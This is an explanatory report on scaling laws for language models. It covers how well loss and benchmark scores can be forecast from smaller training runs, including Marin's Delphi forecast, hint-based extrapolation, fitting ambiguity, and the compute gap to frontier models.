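Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for the benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. The law gives an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again as accuracy nears 100%.

In the ten-token example, if the loss per answer token falls as a power law in compute, a/C^α, the chance of ten correct tokens is exp(−10a/C^α), which is the Apple law with A = 10a. This version has no floor because a correct answer, unlike ordinary text, can in principle be fully predictable. Krajewski and colleagues chose their formula because it fitted the data, so the match doesn't prove that this is the mechanism. Benchmarks also mix easy and hard questions, which the example doesn't account for.

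To test the law, the Apple team fitted it to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 1.7 on HumanEval, but 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible formula with a built-in bend had a slightly larger average error, 2.5 points, but smaller errors on six of the twelve benchmarks.

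The team excluded from each fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such low scores vary a lot from run to run. Their results therefore show that researchers can predict further gains once scores have begun to rise, but not that anyone can predict the start of the rise from models that still score near chance. The dispute over emergence is about this second, harder problem.

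### Delphi's soft scores

Marin reports that Delphi's hard scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. GSM8K scores stay at their floor beyond that point, as one would expect from the thirty-token column for a test that needs several steps.

The compute at which a score starts to rise can vary between model suites, though. In the Apple study, the error on GSM8K was 5.6 points, or 9.7% of the true score, which implies that the held-out models scored somewhere near 58%. They used at most about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than half the compute of the Delphi model that scored 25.9%. Apple's training mixture was 10% worked maths reasoning, and Delphi's mathematical text is different in kind, so the data probably explains much of the gap. Differences in how the two teams ran the test may explain some of it.

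Marin forecasts hard scores in two steps. It first predicts a soft score from compute. For multiple-choice tests, this is the log-probability of the options. For written answers, it is bits per byte, a form of loss that measures how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text. Marin then converts the soft score into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The curve is fitted to other developers' models because Delphi's own small models all score at the floor, so they can't be used to find where the curve turns upwards.

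Van Adrichem and colleagues tried both versions of the second step on GSM8K. When they fitted the S-shaped curve only to Delphi's smaller models, the forecast was almost flat at zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. When they added eleven stronger models from outside Delphi, the curve fitted well, but the forecasts were still poor. The largest Delphi model sits near the steepest part of the curve, so a small error in predicted bits per byte became a large error in accuracy.

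The researchers also point out that a developer training beyond the scale of any public model has no stronger models to borrow. Because the borrowed models have different recipes, the forecast no longer comes from a matched suite alone. Krajewski and colleagues object to two-step methods in general because errors in the first step add to errors in the second.

There is also evidence that soft and hard scores can rank models differently, so a lower loss on the right answer doesn't guarantee a higher score. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models with similar, very low scores on AIME, an American maths competition, and seven on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They ranked each group by loss on the reference solutions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 is chance, the loss ranking reached 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last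 Exam. These models came from several developers and had been through post-training, so the result is weak evidence about models within one suite.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about loss in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, but note that direct tests are expensive and often uninformative early in training. They instead combine several statistics about each token, such as how uncertain the model was and whether the right token was among its top few guesses.

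### Making the test easier

Van Adrichem and colleagues propose another way past the floor. They keep the metric but make the test easier by a controlled amount, measure how models of each size do at each level of help, and extrapolate back to the original test. They call the help a hint and its amount H, where H = 0 is the unchanged test.

They used three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
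- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides a random share of its words.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token the smaller model writes. For Delphi the teacher was Llama 3.1 8B, with the worked solution in its prompt.

In the truncation and masking prompts, the researchers removed the final answer so that a model couldn't simply copy it.

With hints, small models produce scores that a researcher can use. When masking hid half the words of each solution, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help and also with compute. More help acted much like more compute, which led the team to fit a single formula to both:

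accuracy = max(F, L + (U − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-ten logarithm of training compute. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, L and U are its lower and upper limits after rescaling, and F is the floor where unaided scores sit. Because C and H are added together, one unit of hint always has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁). Testing small models with many levels of help shows where the curve climbs. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for a large model without help.

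The team fitted this formula, with logit mixing, to Delphi models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP. It predicted the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points. That model used a thousand times the compute of the largest one in the fit.

The baseline was an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to unaided scores. Fitted to the same models, it forecast a score 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the target's compute, only reduced the error to 12 points. Fitted to just the three smallest models, each with at most 1/5,600 of the target's compute, it forecast too high a score. Scores near zero hardly constrain the curve, so the size and direction of its error depend on which models are included.

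The hinted forecast missed by 3.3 points on average and by 6.6 at worst across nine choices of which models to fit. The original Delphi suite had one run at most budgets, so the researchers trained two more at each of the seven smallest budgets and three at each of two new ones. Without these extra runs, the average error was 10.2 points.

As a control, the team tested a program that gives the model the correct answer with probability H and otherwise gives no help. Scores rise smoothly with H, but the curve is identical for every model that scores zero without help, so it can't show which of those models is closer to succeeding. A hint is useful only if a better model can make fuller use of it.

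There are several reasons for caution about the result:

- The researchers chose the shape of their formula after looking at data from the whole suite, including the largest model. They left that model out of the fit, but it may have influenced the method. Marin's pre-registered forecast of Delphi's loss is a stricter test.
- Results for Delphi depended on the kind of hint. Masking and truncation each missed by a lot beyond a tenfold extrapolation, in opposite directions, and did better when averaged. Truncation gave small models little help, and those below 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% even with the whole solution in front of them.
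- Logit mixing needs a stronger teacher that divides text into the same tokens, which a developer at the frontier may not have.
- Nobody knows how much the 25.9% would vary between runs, since the largest model has only one.

The method also worked on families of post-trained models. For Qwen2.5 on AIME, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100%. It scored 12%. The average of the masking and truncation forecasts missed by 3 points. Over all the families and tests in the main comparison, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. But only Delphi has a single recipe across its sizes, so the researchers can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from their formula and how much from differences in training.

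### What gets worse, or more uneven, with size

Performance on some measures gets worse as models grow, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched in 2022, invited people to submit tasks that show this pattern.

In ranking data from van Adrichem and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 2.6% on 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 2.4%. The team sampled each question 1,024 times, and the difference was larger than sampling noise could explain. Both scores are so low that the gap may reflect lucky styles of guessing more than ability. Scores near the floor can therefore be misleading about trends, even after the sampling noise is gone.

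The best-controlled case of inverse scaling is the Chinese reading-time study by Zhu and colleagues, which compared five models trained on the same corpus of 30 billion tokens. They measured how much each model's word probabilities improved on reading-time predictions made from word length and frequency alone. The table shows this improvement for total reading time, averaged over late checkpoints. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

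| Reading material | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

On the news reports, the middle-sized models had the most predictive power. On the encyclopaedia-style passages, the largest model had lost most of that power. More training had a similar effect. On the news reports, the 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted total reading time best after about 2.5 billion tokens of training and then got worse. Earlier English studies found the best match with readers at a similar point, two billion tokens.

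One explanation from the English work is that large models become too good at predicting rare words, such as unusual names that still slow readers down. Another is that reading times follow simple statistics about which words tend to appear next to each other, and models move away from these as they get larger and train longer. Zhu and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since models predicted reading times on the news reports and encyclopaedia-style passages less well as they moved away from three-word statistics. But the 1.4-billion-parameter model moved away by the same amount on the novel and the news reports, while its predictive power for total reading time fell 3% from its peak on the novel and 24% on the news.

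The model is still learning as this score declines, because its loss keeps falling. The score measures how closely the model resembles people, who are imperfect predictors, so a model can improve past the point where its errors are most like ours.

One effect in the Pythia models appears only at larger sizes and makes performance more uneven. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models do better on questions whose key terms appear often in their training text. They gave the models trivia questions and simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplying a number between 0 and 99 by one between 1 and 50. They then counted how often each number or name had appeared in the text each checkpoint had been trained on.

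Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on frequent terms after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of training. This link between term frequency and performance was largely absent in smaller models. On multiplication, the performance gap between the most and least frequent tenths of numbers widened during training.

Two features of the suite's training are unlikely to explain the timing. The researchers used the models trained on text without near-duplicates, which repeat some of that text late in training, but step 65,000 falls well within the first pass. The two largest Pythia models also had their random starting weights drawn differently, but the effect begins one size below them.

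A floor effect may explain part of this, however. Models below a billion parameters rarely got the sums right, even with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, and a model that fails on nearly every question can't show a gap between frequent and rare terms. The frequency effect could therefore be another change that looks sudden because answers are scored as right or wrong, while the small models' probabilities already show a smoother preference for frequent terms. Pythia's checkpoints are public, so anyone could test this by measuring the probability that the small models give to the right answers for frequent and rare terms.

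## How far beyond its largest model can a suite predict?

Delphi's forecast, the longest that outsiders can check, went about 300 times past the largest run used to fit it and missed the measured loss by 0.2%. Developers have reported longer extrapolations, but without the numbers others would need to measure the error. Further out, several curves can fit the same small runs about equally well and still give very different predictions for large ones.

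The distance of a forecast is the compute of the held-out run divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit. The error from using the wrong formula grows with distance. For example, if Hoffmann and colleagues' constants describe a recipe exactly, a researcher would make this kind of error by fitting a plain power law, with no floor, through the losses at 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Distance past 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | True loss | Forecast without a floor | Miss |
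|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.34 | 2.30 | 1.7% |
| 8 times | 2.25 | 2.17 | 3.6% |
| 333 times | 2.00 | 1.73 | 14% |

Porian and colleagues' extra run used about three times the compute of their largest sweep, and Chen and colleagues' used eight times. Both results fell on the fitted curve. A miss of 1.7% is about 0.04 in loss, which is large enough to notice if repeated runs differ by about 0.01. Tests this close to the fitted range can therefore detect a missing floor, but they are poor at detecting a floor that is only slightly wrong.

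### Delphi's forecast

Marin published its forecast for the 10²³ FLOP run in advance. This matters because fitting a scaling law involves many choices, such as which runs to drop and how to weight the errors, and a researcher who already knows the result can unintentionally make the choices that reproduce it.

An error of 0.2% in loss, or about 0.004 on a loss of 2, corresponds to a larger error in compute because loss changes slowly at this scale. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a developer near 10²³ FLOP would need about 8% more compute to lower the loss by that much. That is still very good for a forecast this far beyond the suite's largest model. In the table above, a formula without a floor would have missed by about 70 times as much.

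According to Marin, the forecast used "300× less compute than the training run itself", but this compares only the largest run with the largest fitted run. *Ambiguous Fits* gives the sweep's top budget more exactly as 3.64 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which makes the ratio about 275. The forecast needed all 81 runs in the sweep, so it used more compute in total than either ratio implies.

Marin spread the 81 runs over seven compute budgets, from 3.28 × 10¹⁸ to 3.64 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the budgets were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and each had the same number of runs, the sum is:

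- each budget is about 2.2 times the one below it, so one run at every budget costs 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- each budget has 81/7, or about 11.6, runs
- the whole sweep costs about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, a thirteenth of the largest run.

The true split between budgets may differ, but even if all 81 runs had used the top budget, they would have taken 2.9 × 10²² FLOP in total, less than a third of the largest run's compute. The sweep therefore took much less compute than the run it was used to predict, but the reduction is nearer 13-fold than 300-fold.

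Neither figure includes the search for good hyperparameters. *Meta Models* describes a separate Delphi sweep of 3,737 runs that varied seven optimiser settings at 24 combinations of network width, batch size and training length. A developer starting with an untested recipe would need some search of this kind before the scaling sweep, and the compute for that search would lower the saving further.

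The larger the target run, the more compute the sweep saves. The same sweep would use less than a thousandth of the compute of a run at 10²⁵ FLOP. But that run would use about 27,000 times as much compute as the largest fitted run, and nobody has tested Delphi's law anywhere near that far beyond the runs it was fitted to.

Delphi's six other held-out runs, three at 10²¹ FLOP and three at 10²², test the law at about 3 and 27 times the compute of the sweep's largest model. Together they used about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly four times the estimated compute of the whole sweep.

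### Longer forecasts with fewer public numbers

Samir Gadre's team also forecast loss for two training runs, using experiments that took about 300 times less compute. The team's testbed had 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three kinds of text. One of the two runs trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens (20 per parameter). The other trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens (about 640 per parameter). By the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, the runs used 5.7 × 10²¹ and 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

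The smaller model's run is the more unusual test because it used far more text than the compute-optimal amount. Developers of released families often train their small models this way, so a scaling law that covers long training could help researchers compare the sizes in such a family. Delphi's forecast covers only runs near the best split of compute between model size and training text.

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 went much further. In its 2023 technical report, the company said it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of code from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute. The report shows the fitted curve passing close to GPT-4, but it gives compute only relative to GPT-4's total, and OpenAI did not release the smaller models. Outsiders can't refit the curve or learn when OpenAI settled on its formula. The result is still the best-known sign that loss curves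 can hold at 10,000 times the compute of the models used to fit them.

Meta used sweeps of up to 10²² FLOP to plan a Llama 3 training run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 3,800 times larger. The run is a weaker test of the loss curve than that ratio suggests, because Meta needed the sweeps mainly to divide the compute between parameters and tokens, and a moderate error in that split raises the loss only slightly. Llama 3 could therefore have turned out well even if the sweeps had forecast its loss poorly.

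Forecasting test scores takes an extra step. In 2024, Akshita Bhagia's team at the Allen Institute for AI used small models of several sizes to predict the OLMo family's loss on each task, then converted that loss into accuracy.

| Test | Largest run in the fit (FLOP) | Target run (FLOP) | Distance | Result for loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porian and colleagues | – | – | 3 | On the fitted trend |
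| Chen and colleagues | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 8 | On the fitted curve |
| Gadre's team | – | 5.7 × 10²¹ and 7.6 × 10²¹ | 300 | Forecast for both runs |
| Delphi | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 10²³ | 275 | Missed by 0.2%, forecast published in advance |
| Llama 3 | 10²² | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3,800 | Sweeps mainly set the model's size |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²¹ | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 | Close on a chart, with no absolute compute |

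### Two curves that agree up to 10²³ FLOP

A forecast can be accurate at one distance and still leave the loss at a thousand times more compute uncertain. In the example below, two invented curves both start at a loss of 3.0 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Curve A has a floor of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.10. Curve B has a higher floor, 1.8, but approaches it faster, with an exponent of 0.141.

| Compute (FLOP) | Curve A | Curve B | B relative to A |
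|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 10²¹ | 2.69 | 2.67 | −0.9% |
| 10²² | 2.45 | 2.43 | −0.8% |
| 10²³ | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.10 | 2.13 | +1.4% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.97 | 2.04 | +3.1% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.82 | 1.94 | +6.3% |

The curves differ by at most about 1% between 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP. If a developer had fitted both to smaller runs and then trained a model at 10²³ FLOP, a measured loss of 2.25 would have confirmed both. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 5,000 times as much compute, they differ by 6%.

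That 6% gap corresponds to a much larger gap in compute. To reach a loss of 1.94, a developer needs 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if curve A is right and 5 × 10²⁶ if curve B is right, about 21 times as much. This ratio depends heavily on the loss chosen, so it means little unless that loss is stated. Curve A reaches 1.82 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but curve B would need more than 500,000 times that compute because 1.82 is so close to its floor of 1.8.

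More precise small runs could separate these curves. Inside the range, the curves differ most near 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, by about 0.026. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.01, the average of four repeats has a standard error of 0.005, so the gap is about five times the standard error. But poor tuning can shift losses by far more than 0.026, as it did in Porian and colleagues' smallest runs, and repeating a badly tuned run does not correct it. Slightly poor settings would cause the same problem in a single run at 10²⁴ FLOP, where the curves differ by about 0.03.

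### How much real sweeps leave open

*Ambiguous Fits* looks for pairs of curves like these in four real sets of runs: Delphi's 81 sweep runs, Llama 3's 133, the 149 from Krajewski and colleagues at Apple, and 123 of Hoffmann and colleagues' original runs. The fits to all four use the five-constant formula, which has separate penalties for N and D.

Researchers usually fit this formula by starting from many guesses for the constants and adjusting each guess until the fit stops improving. They keep the best result, which may not be the best possible fit. *Ambiguous Fits* did this from 3,125 starting guesses, then searched for other sets of constants that fitted the runs at least as well. Of these, it kept the sets with the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest run's compute.

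For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the two extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss, depending on the set of runs. The true ranges could be wider but not narrower, because the search may have missed more extreme curves.

Marin's Delphi forecast was for a run of about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 300 times the compute of the largest sweep run. The forecast had an error of 0.2%, but other curves fit the same 81 losses at least as well as the standard one and disagree by a factor of 14 or more in compute at that scale. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, using 14 times the compute there lowers the loss by about 0.10, which is 25 times the forecast's error.

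These results are compatible, for two reasons. First, the range covers the most extreme acceptable curves, while Marin had to publish only one forecast. Second, part of the range comes from a poor search for the best fit. The standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the smallest possible, so many of the curves counted as equally good only matched a mediocre fit. Using more starting guesses usually narrowed the range, though not always. On the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting guesses found a better fit than 3,125.

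Delphi's success shows that Marin's method led to a good choice of curve, but the data alone may not have determined that choice. A single success this far beyond the suite's largest model could be luck, so the case for the method would be stronger if it had succeeded on several recipes, with forecasts published in advance each time.

*Ambiguous Fits* also describes a search that can prove how close a fit is to the best one. The search divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates, for each box, the smallest error that any curve inside could have. If that error is larger than that of the best curve found so far, it discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats. The search ends when no remaining box could improve the fit by more than a chosen amount.

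A similar search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all the near-best curves. It is fast for formulas with three constants. For the five-constant formula, proving the range to a tight enough tolerance would have taken more computation than the researchers had allotted, so the figures of 14 and 146 come from an ordinary search. Nobody yet knows how much of the range would remain if every fit were the best possible.

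Better fitting does not always remove the ambiguity. The researchers simulated ten runs between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, with 2% random noise, and fitted the simpler three-constant formula. Two curves had nearly identical errors, both within 1% of the smallest possible, but at 3 × 10²³ FLOP they implied a 75-fold difference in compute. The example is deliberately hard, though, because the true losses follow two different power laws joined in the middle. The noise is also large, since 2% of a loss of 2 is 0.04, ten times Delphi's miss. Real sweeps with less noise could leave a narrower range of estimates.

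The quantity the fit minimises also matters. The fast fitting method in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* minimises squared errors in the loss itself. It is more common to fit the logarithm of the loss and give outliers less weight. *Ambiguous Fits* reports, as an informal observation, that fitting the logarithm extrapolated better, but the fast method doesn't apply directly to that kind of fit.

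### Does a different formula extrapolate better?

All of these fits assume that the formula is right, but it can only be an approximation for the middle of the range. As the number of training tokens shrinks towards zero, the formula with separate penalties predicts that loss grows without limit, yet a model that guesses uniformly among Delphi's 128,256 tokens has a loss of only 11.8. The formula also never predicts that a larger model will do worse on unseen text, which happens when a model overfits a small dataset.

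Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, identify an error inside the normal range. Because Hoffmann and colleagues' formula adds the two penalties, the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on the amount of training text. At Meta, Videau and colleagues estimated how the benefit of parameters changes with text across a grid of runs. They found that parameters help more when there is more text to learn from. Their formula adds one constant, k, to represent this:

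L(N, D) = E + (P/N^p + Q/D^q)^k

When k is 1, this is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. When k is below 1, adding text makes additional parameters more useful, as in their data.

They tested it on two grids. Their own has 134 runs, with models of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and up to 9.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The other is another team's public grid of 404 runs, with up to 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. They fitted each formula to part of a grid, then forecast runs with both more parameters and more text than any in the fit. For their own grid, they forecast three runs of about 10²² FLOP.

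They also tried fitting only the low-compute edges of each grid, which are small models trained on varying amounts of text and models of varying sizes trained on very little text. The table shows the average error on the distant runs.

| Runs used for the fit | Total compute of those runs (FLOP) | Error, added penalties | Error, with the extra constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's grid, full | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 5.17% | 0.70% |
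| Meta's grid, edges only | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 14.63% | 1.15% |
| Public grid, full | 5.0 × 10²² | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| Public grid, edges only | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 9.82% | 1.51% |

On Meta's full grid, the older formula's predictions were off by 0.81% on average inside the fitted range, but by over 5% at only about ten times beyond the largest fitted run. A good fit inside the range is therefore a poor guide to accuracy outside it. On a loss of 2.5, a 5% error is about 0.13, which is more than the improvement expected from some tenfold increases in compute.

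The new formula is not always better. The two formulas had about the same error on the full public grid. They also performed about equally on runs with computer code and on Hoffmann and colleagues' original data, where the fitted k was between 0.77 and 0.90, close to the older formula's value of 1. On the public grid, the new formula predicted better when fitted to only the edges than when fitted to all the runs, even though the edges contain less information. Differences of a percentage point or less in these tests may therefore be partly chance.

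Extra constants don't guarantee a better forecast either. Videau and colleagues also tried a formula with nine constants. Its predictions for the distant runs were off by 3.98% on Meta's full grid and 2.43% on the public one, with large differences between repeated fits. They suspect this is partly because so many constants are hard to fit.

Fitting only the edges could make long forecasts take much less compute. On Meta's grid, the edge runs together used about a fifteenth of the compute of one distant run, and the new formula still predicted the distant runs to within about 1%. An edge-only fit is risky, though, because it has no runs in the middle that could show the formula is wrong. With the older formula, the same edge runs gave an error of nearly 15%.

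Forecasting loss along a single path is easier than forecasting it for every combination of N and D. Videau and colleagues held out the 112 runs on the public grid that used the most compute and grouped the runs by their ratio of tokens to parameters. Near the best ratio, a simple curve with a floor, fitted separately at each ratio, missed by 0.77%, the new formula by 0.88% and the older one by 3.47%. Delphi's held-out runs all lie close to the best ratio, so Marin's forecast was also the easier kind. Its accuracy is weak evidence of how well the same law would predict a heavily overtrained model like the smaller ones in Llama 3.

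The two formulas also give different loss floors. On Meta's full grid, the fitted floor was 1.75 with added penalties and 1.14 with the new constant. The fitted constants imply compute exponents of about 0.16 and 0.11, respectively, for well-divided runs. As in the two invented curves, the lower floor goes with a slower approach, but these fits use real runs and the gap between the floors is twice as large.

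The fitted loss floor fell from 0.45 to 0.03 on the public grid. Videau and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the loss could fall almost to zero. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data can't distinguish a constant floor from a part of the loss that shrinks very slowly. A larger run would help only if the two explanations predicted clearly different losses at its size.

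Advice about how to divide compute between parameters and tokens also becomes uncertain. On the public grid, the two formulas' recommended tokens per parameter differ by about ten times at one power of ten past the data, and by about a hundred times at the compute of frontier runs. As compute grows, the new formula recommends fewer tokens per parameter on the public grid but more on Meta's grid.

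### Error bars on a forecast

A forecast should include a range, but the usual ranges are too narrow far beyond the largest model in the suite. A standard 90% interval assumes that the formula is correct and that the scatter around it follows a bell curve. It therefore accounts for noise in the runs but not for the chance that the curve has the wrong shape, which matters more the further the forecast extends. In a simulation on Pythia-like data, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (*Conformalized Scaling Laws*) show that such intervals contain the true loss less often than they should at compute levels beyond the fit.

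Errors in the fitting software can also make intervals too narrow. According to *Ambiguous Fits*, a 2024 reanalysis by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann and colleagues' program had stopped too early while calculating its confidence intervals, which made them implausibly narrow. The range between near-best curves is a useful addition, but it still depends on the chosen formula. If Videau and colleagues are right that the formula bends the wrong way at the edges, the true value could lie outside even that range.

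Each loss in the four sets also comes from a single run, so the fit could have differed with other random seeds. *Ambiguous Fits* leaves this source of error for later work. Delphi's repeated runs provide some of the information needed to account for it, but only at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, outside the range of the fit.

### Forecasting mixture-of-experts models

Delphi's models are dense, but Marin has since applied the same approach to mixture-of-experts models, whose loss can depend on both the active and total parameter counts. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token. Marin published a forecast loss of 2.252 before training. If only active parameters are counted, the run would take about a trillion tokens by the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D.

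Backlist, a site that ranks posts about technology, says in its summary of the post that the run reached a lower loss than forecast. That is still an error in the scaling law's prediction. The summary doesn't give the size of the error, so the result can't yet be compared with Delphi's 0.2% as evidence of accuracy.

Marin's "Hero Run", a larger test now in progress, trains a model with about 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Marin extrapolated its official scaling law from four smaller mixture-of-experts runs, far fewer than Delphi's 81. If the law has the usual three constants, four runs leave only one spare measurement for checking whether the formula fits.

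*Meta Models* compares that law with a forecast from TabPFN, a neural network trained to predict missing values in tables of numbers. On 25 August 2026, the researchers froze a forecast that used the four smaller runs and the Hero Run's first five measurements, which covered the first 3.84% of training. By 24 September, the Hero Run had produced 14 more measurements, reaching 14.6% of training. On average, TabPFN's forecasts missed by 0.022 and Marin's official law missed by 0.058.

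TabPFN's advantage came entirely from the early measurements. When the researchers gave it only the four smaller runs, it missed by 0.079, more than Marin's law did. Its 90% interval contained all 14 later measurements, but forecast errors at neighbouring points on one training curve tend to be correlated, so this is closer to one independent success than to 14.

An average miss of 0.058 is about 14 times Delphi's, but the two aren't directly comparable because Delphi's forecast was for the final loss, while these measurements come from early in training. Marin's law could mispredict the loss during training and still predict the final loss correctly.

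Updating a forecast during training also works for Delphi. When the researchers gave TabPFN the first 20% of each of Delphi's seven held-out runs, its average error over the rest of the run fell by 56%, though the improvement varied between runs. A developer could use this to detect an unstable run or a badly chosen learning rate long before the end, but only after using a fifth of the run's compute.

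## Why do the suites stop far below frontier compute?

The public suites stop thousands of times below the largest commercial runs partly because very few organisations can pay for a frontier run. But price can't be the whole explanation, because a run ten times the size of Delphi's largest would cost a few million dollars, and several developers, including Marin, have trained models well above that size. They put the compute into one useful model, and many of those who trained smaller matched models to plan it didn't release them.

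### The size of the gap

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training runs, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, its largest published estimate as of September 2025. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so some 2026 runs may well be larger. The estimate may also include post-training. If a large share of Grok 4's compute went there, the gap in pretraining, the stage the suites study, is smaller than the gap in the raw figures.

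Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, fall between the suites and the frontier. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post from a company that develops coding models, estimates training compute for several of them with the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, counting only active parameters. Its largest estimate is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports that Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the same rule. That figure is rough because the tokens include images, audio and video as well as text.

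Two other mixture-of-experts models from 2026 are more relevant to this comparison because their developers planned them with ladders, which are series of smaller runs that share one recipe. Beam, from the company Reflection, has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Marin's Hero Run was still training in September, when researchers compared forecasts of its loss. It finished pretraining on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026).

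| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Times below Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12B | 2.0 × 10²² | 25,000 |
| Delphi, 25B | 10²³ | 5,000 |
| OPT, 175B | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1,600 |
| Marin's Hero Run | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 150 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 52 |
| Inkling | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 13 |
| Grok 4 (Epoch's estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

Public suites became better controlled between 2022 and 2026, but they didn't get bigger. The largest OPT model, from 2022, used about three times as much compute as Delphi's largest, from 2026. GPT-4 used about a thousand times as much compute as Pythia's largest model, which came out within weeks of it in 2023. Grok 4 used about five thousand times as much as Delphi's largest.

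FLOP counts are the right measure of how far a fitted curve must be extrapolated, but a poor measure of how far a model lags in quality, because recipes improve. Magic claims that its current recipe matches DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on private code with about a fiftieth of the compute, though it measured this on test sets it built itself and has not yet released the model. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) reports a smaller gain for Marin's 129-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which achieved a 6.7-fold theoretical speedup over the dense Delphi recipe, or 3.6-fold on the chips it ran on. Hall also says that the run came within 1% of its preregistered loss.

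Such gains make it hard to justify extending an old suite. A lab that trained a Delphi model at 10²⁴ FLOP would get a loss that its newer recipe could reach with much less compute. Magic is a more extreme case. It says the recipe it used in September 2026 was 24 times as efficient as its July recipe, which was itself 11 times as efficient as the one from early 2026. Magic trained a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP on each of the three recipes. These runs used similar amounts of compute but very different recipes, whereas a matched suite varies the compute and keeps the recipe fixed.

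### What the smaller models add

A suite needs small models as well as a large one, but the small ones add little to the total. Suppose the largest run uses C operations and each smaller run uses a tenth of the one above it. The total is

C + C/10 + C/100 + … ≈ 1.11 × C

The smaller runs together therefore add about 11% to the top run's compute. Real suites add more because their sizes are closer together, they repeat runs, or they split each compute budget between parameters and tokens in several ways.

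| Design | Total compute, relative to the largest run |
|---|---|
| One run for each factor of ten | 1.1 |
| Cerebras-GPT (seven sizes, 20 tokens per parameter) | 1.3 |
| Delphi (81 sweep runs and six repeated held-out runs) | 1.4 |
| Pythia (eight sizes, same tokens for each) | 2.0 |
| Pythia, both copies of the suite | 4.0 |
| Five splits at every factor of ten, including the top | 5.6 |

Pythia's total compute is high because its seven smaller models together have about as many parameters as the largest one, and all eight trained on the same number of tokens. Cerebras-GPT's smaller models trained on less text, so they account for much less of that suite's total.

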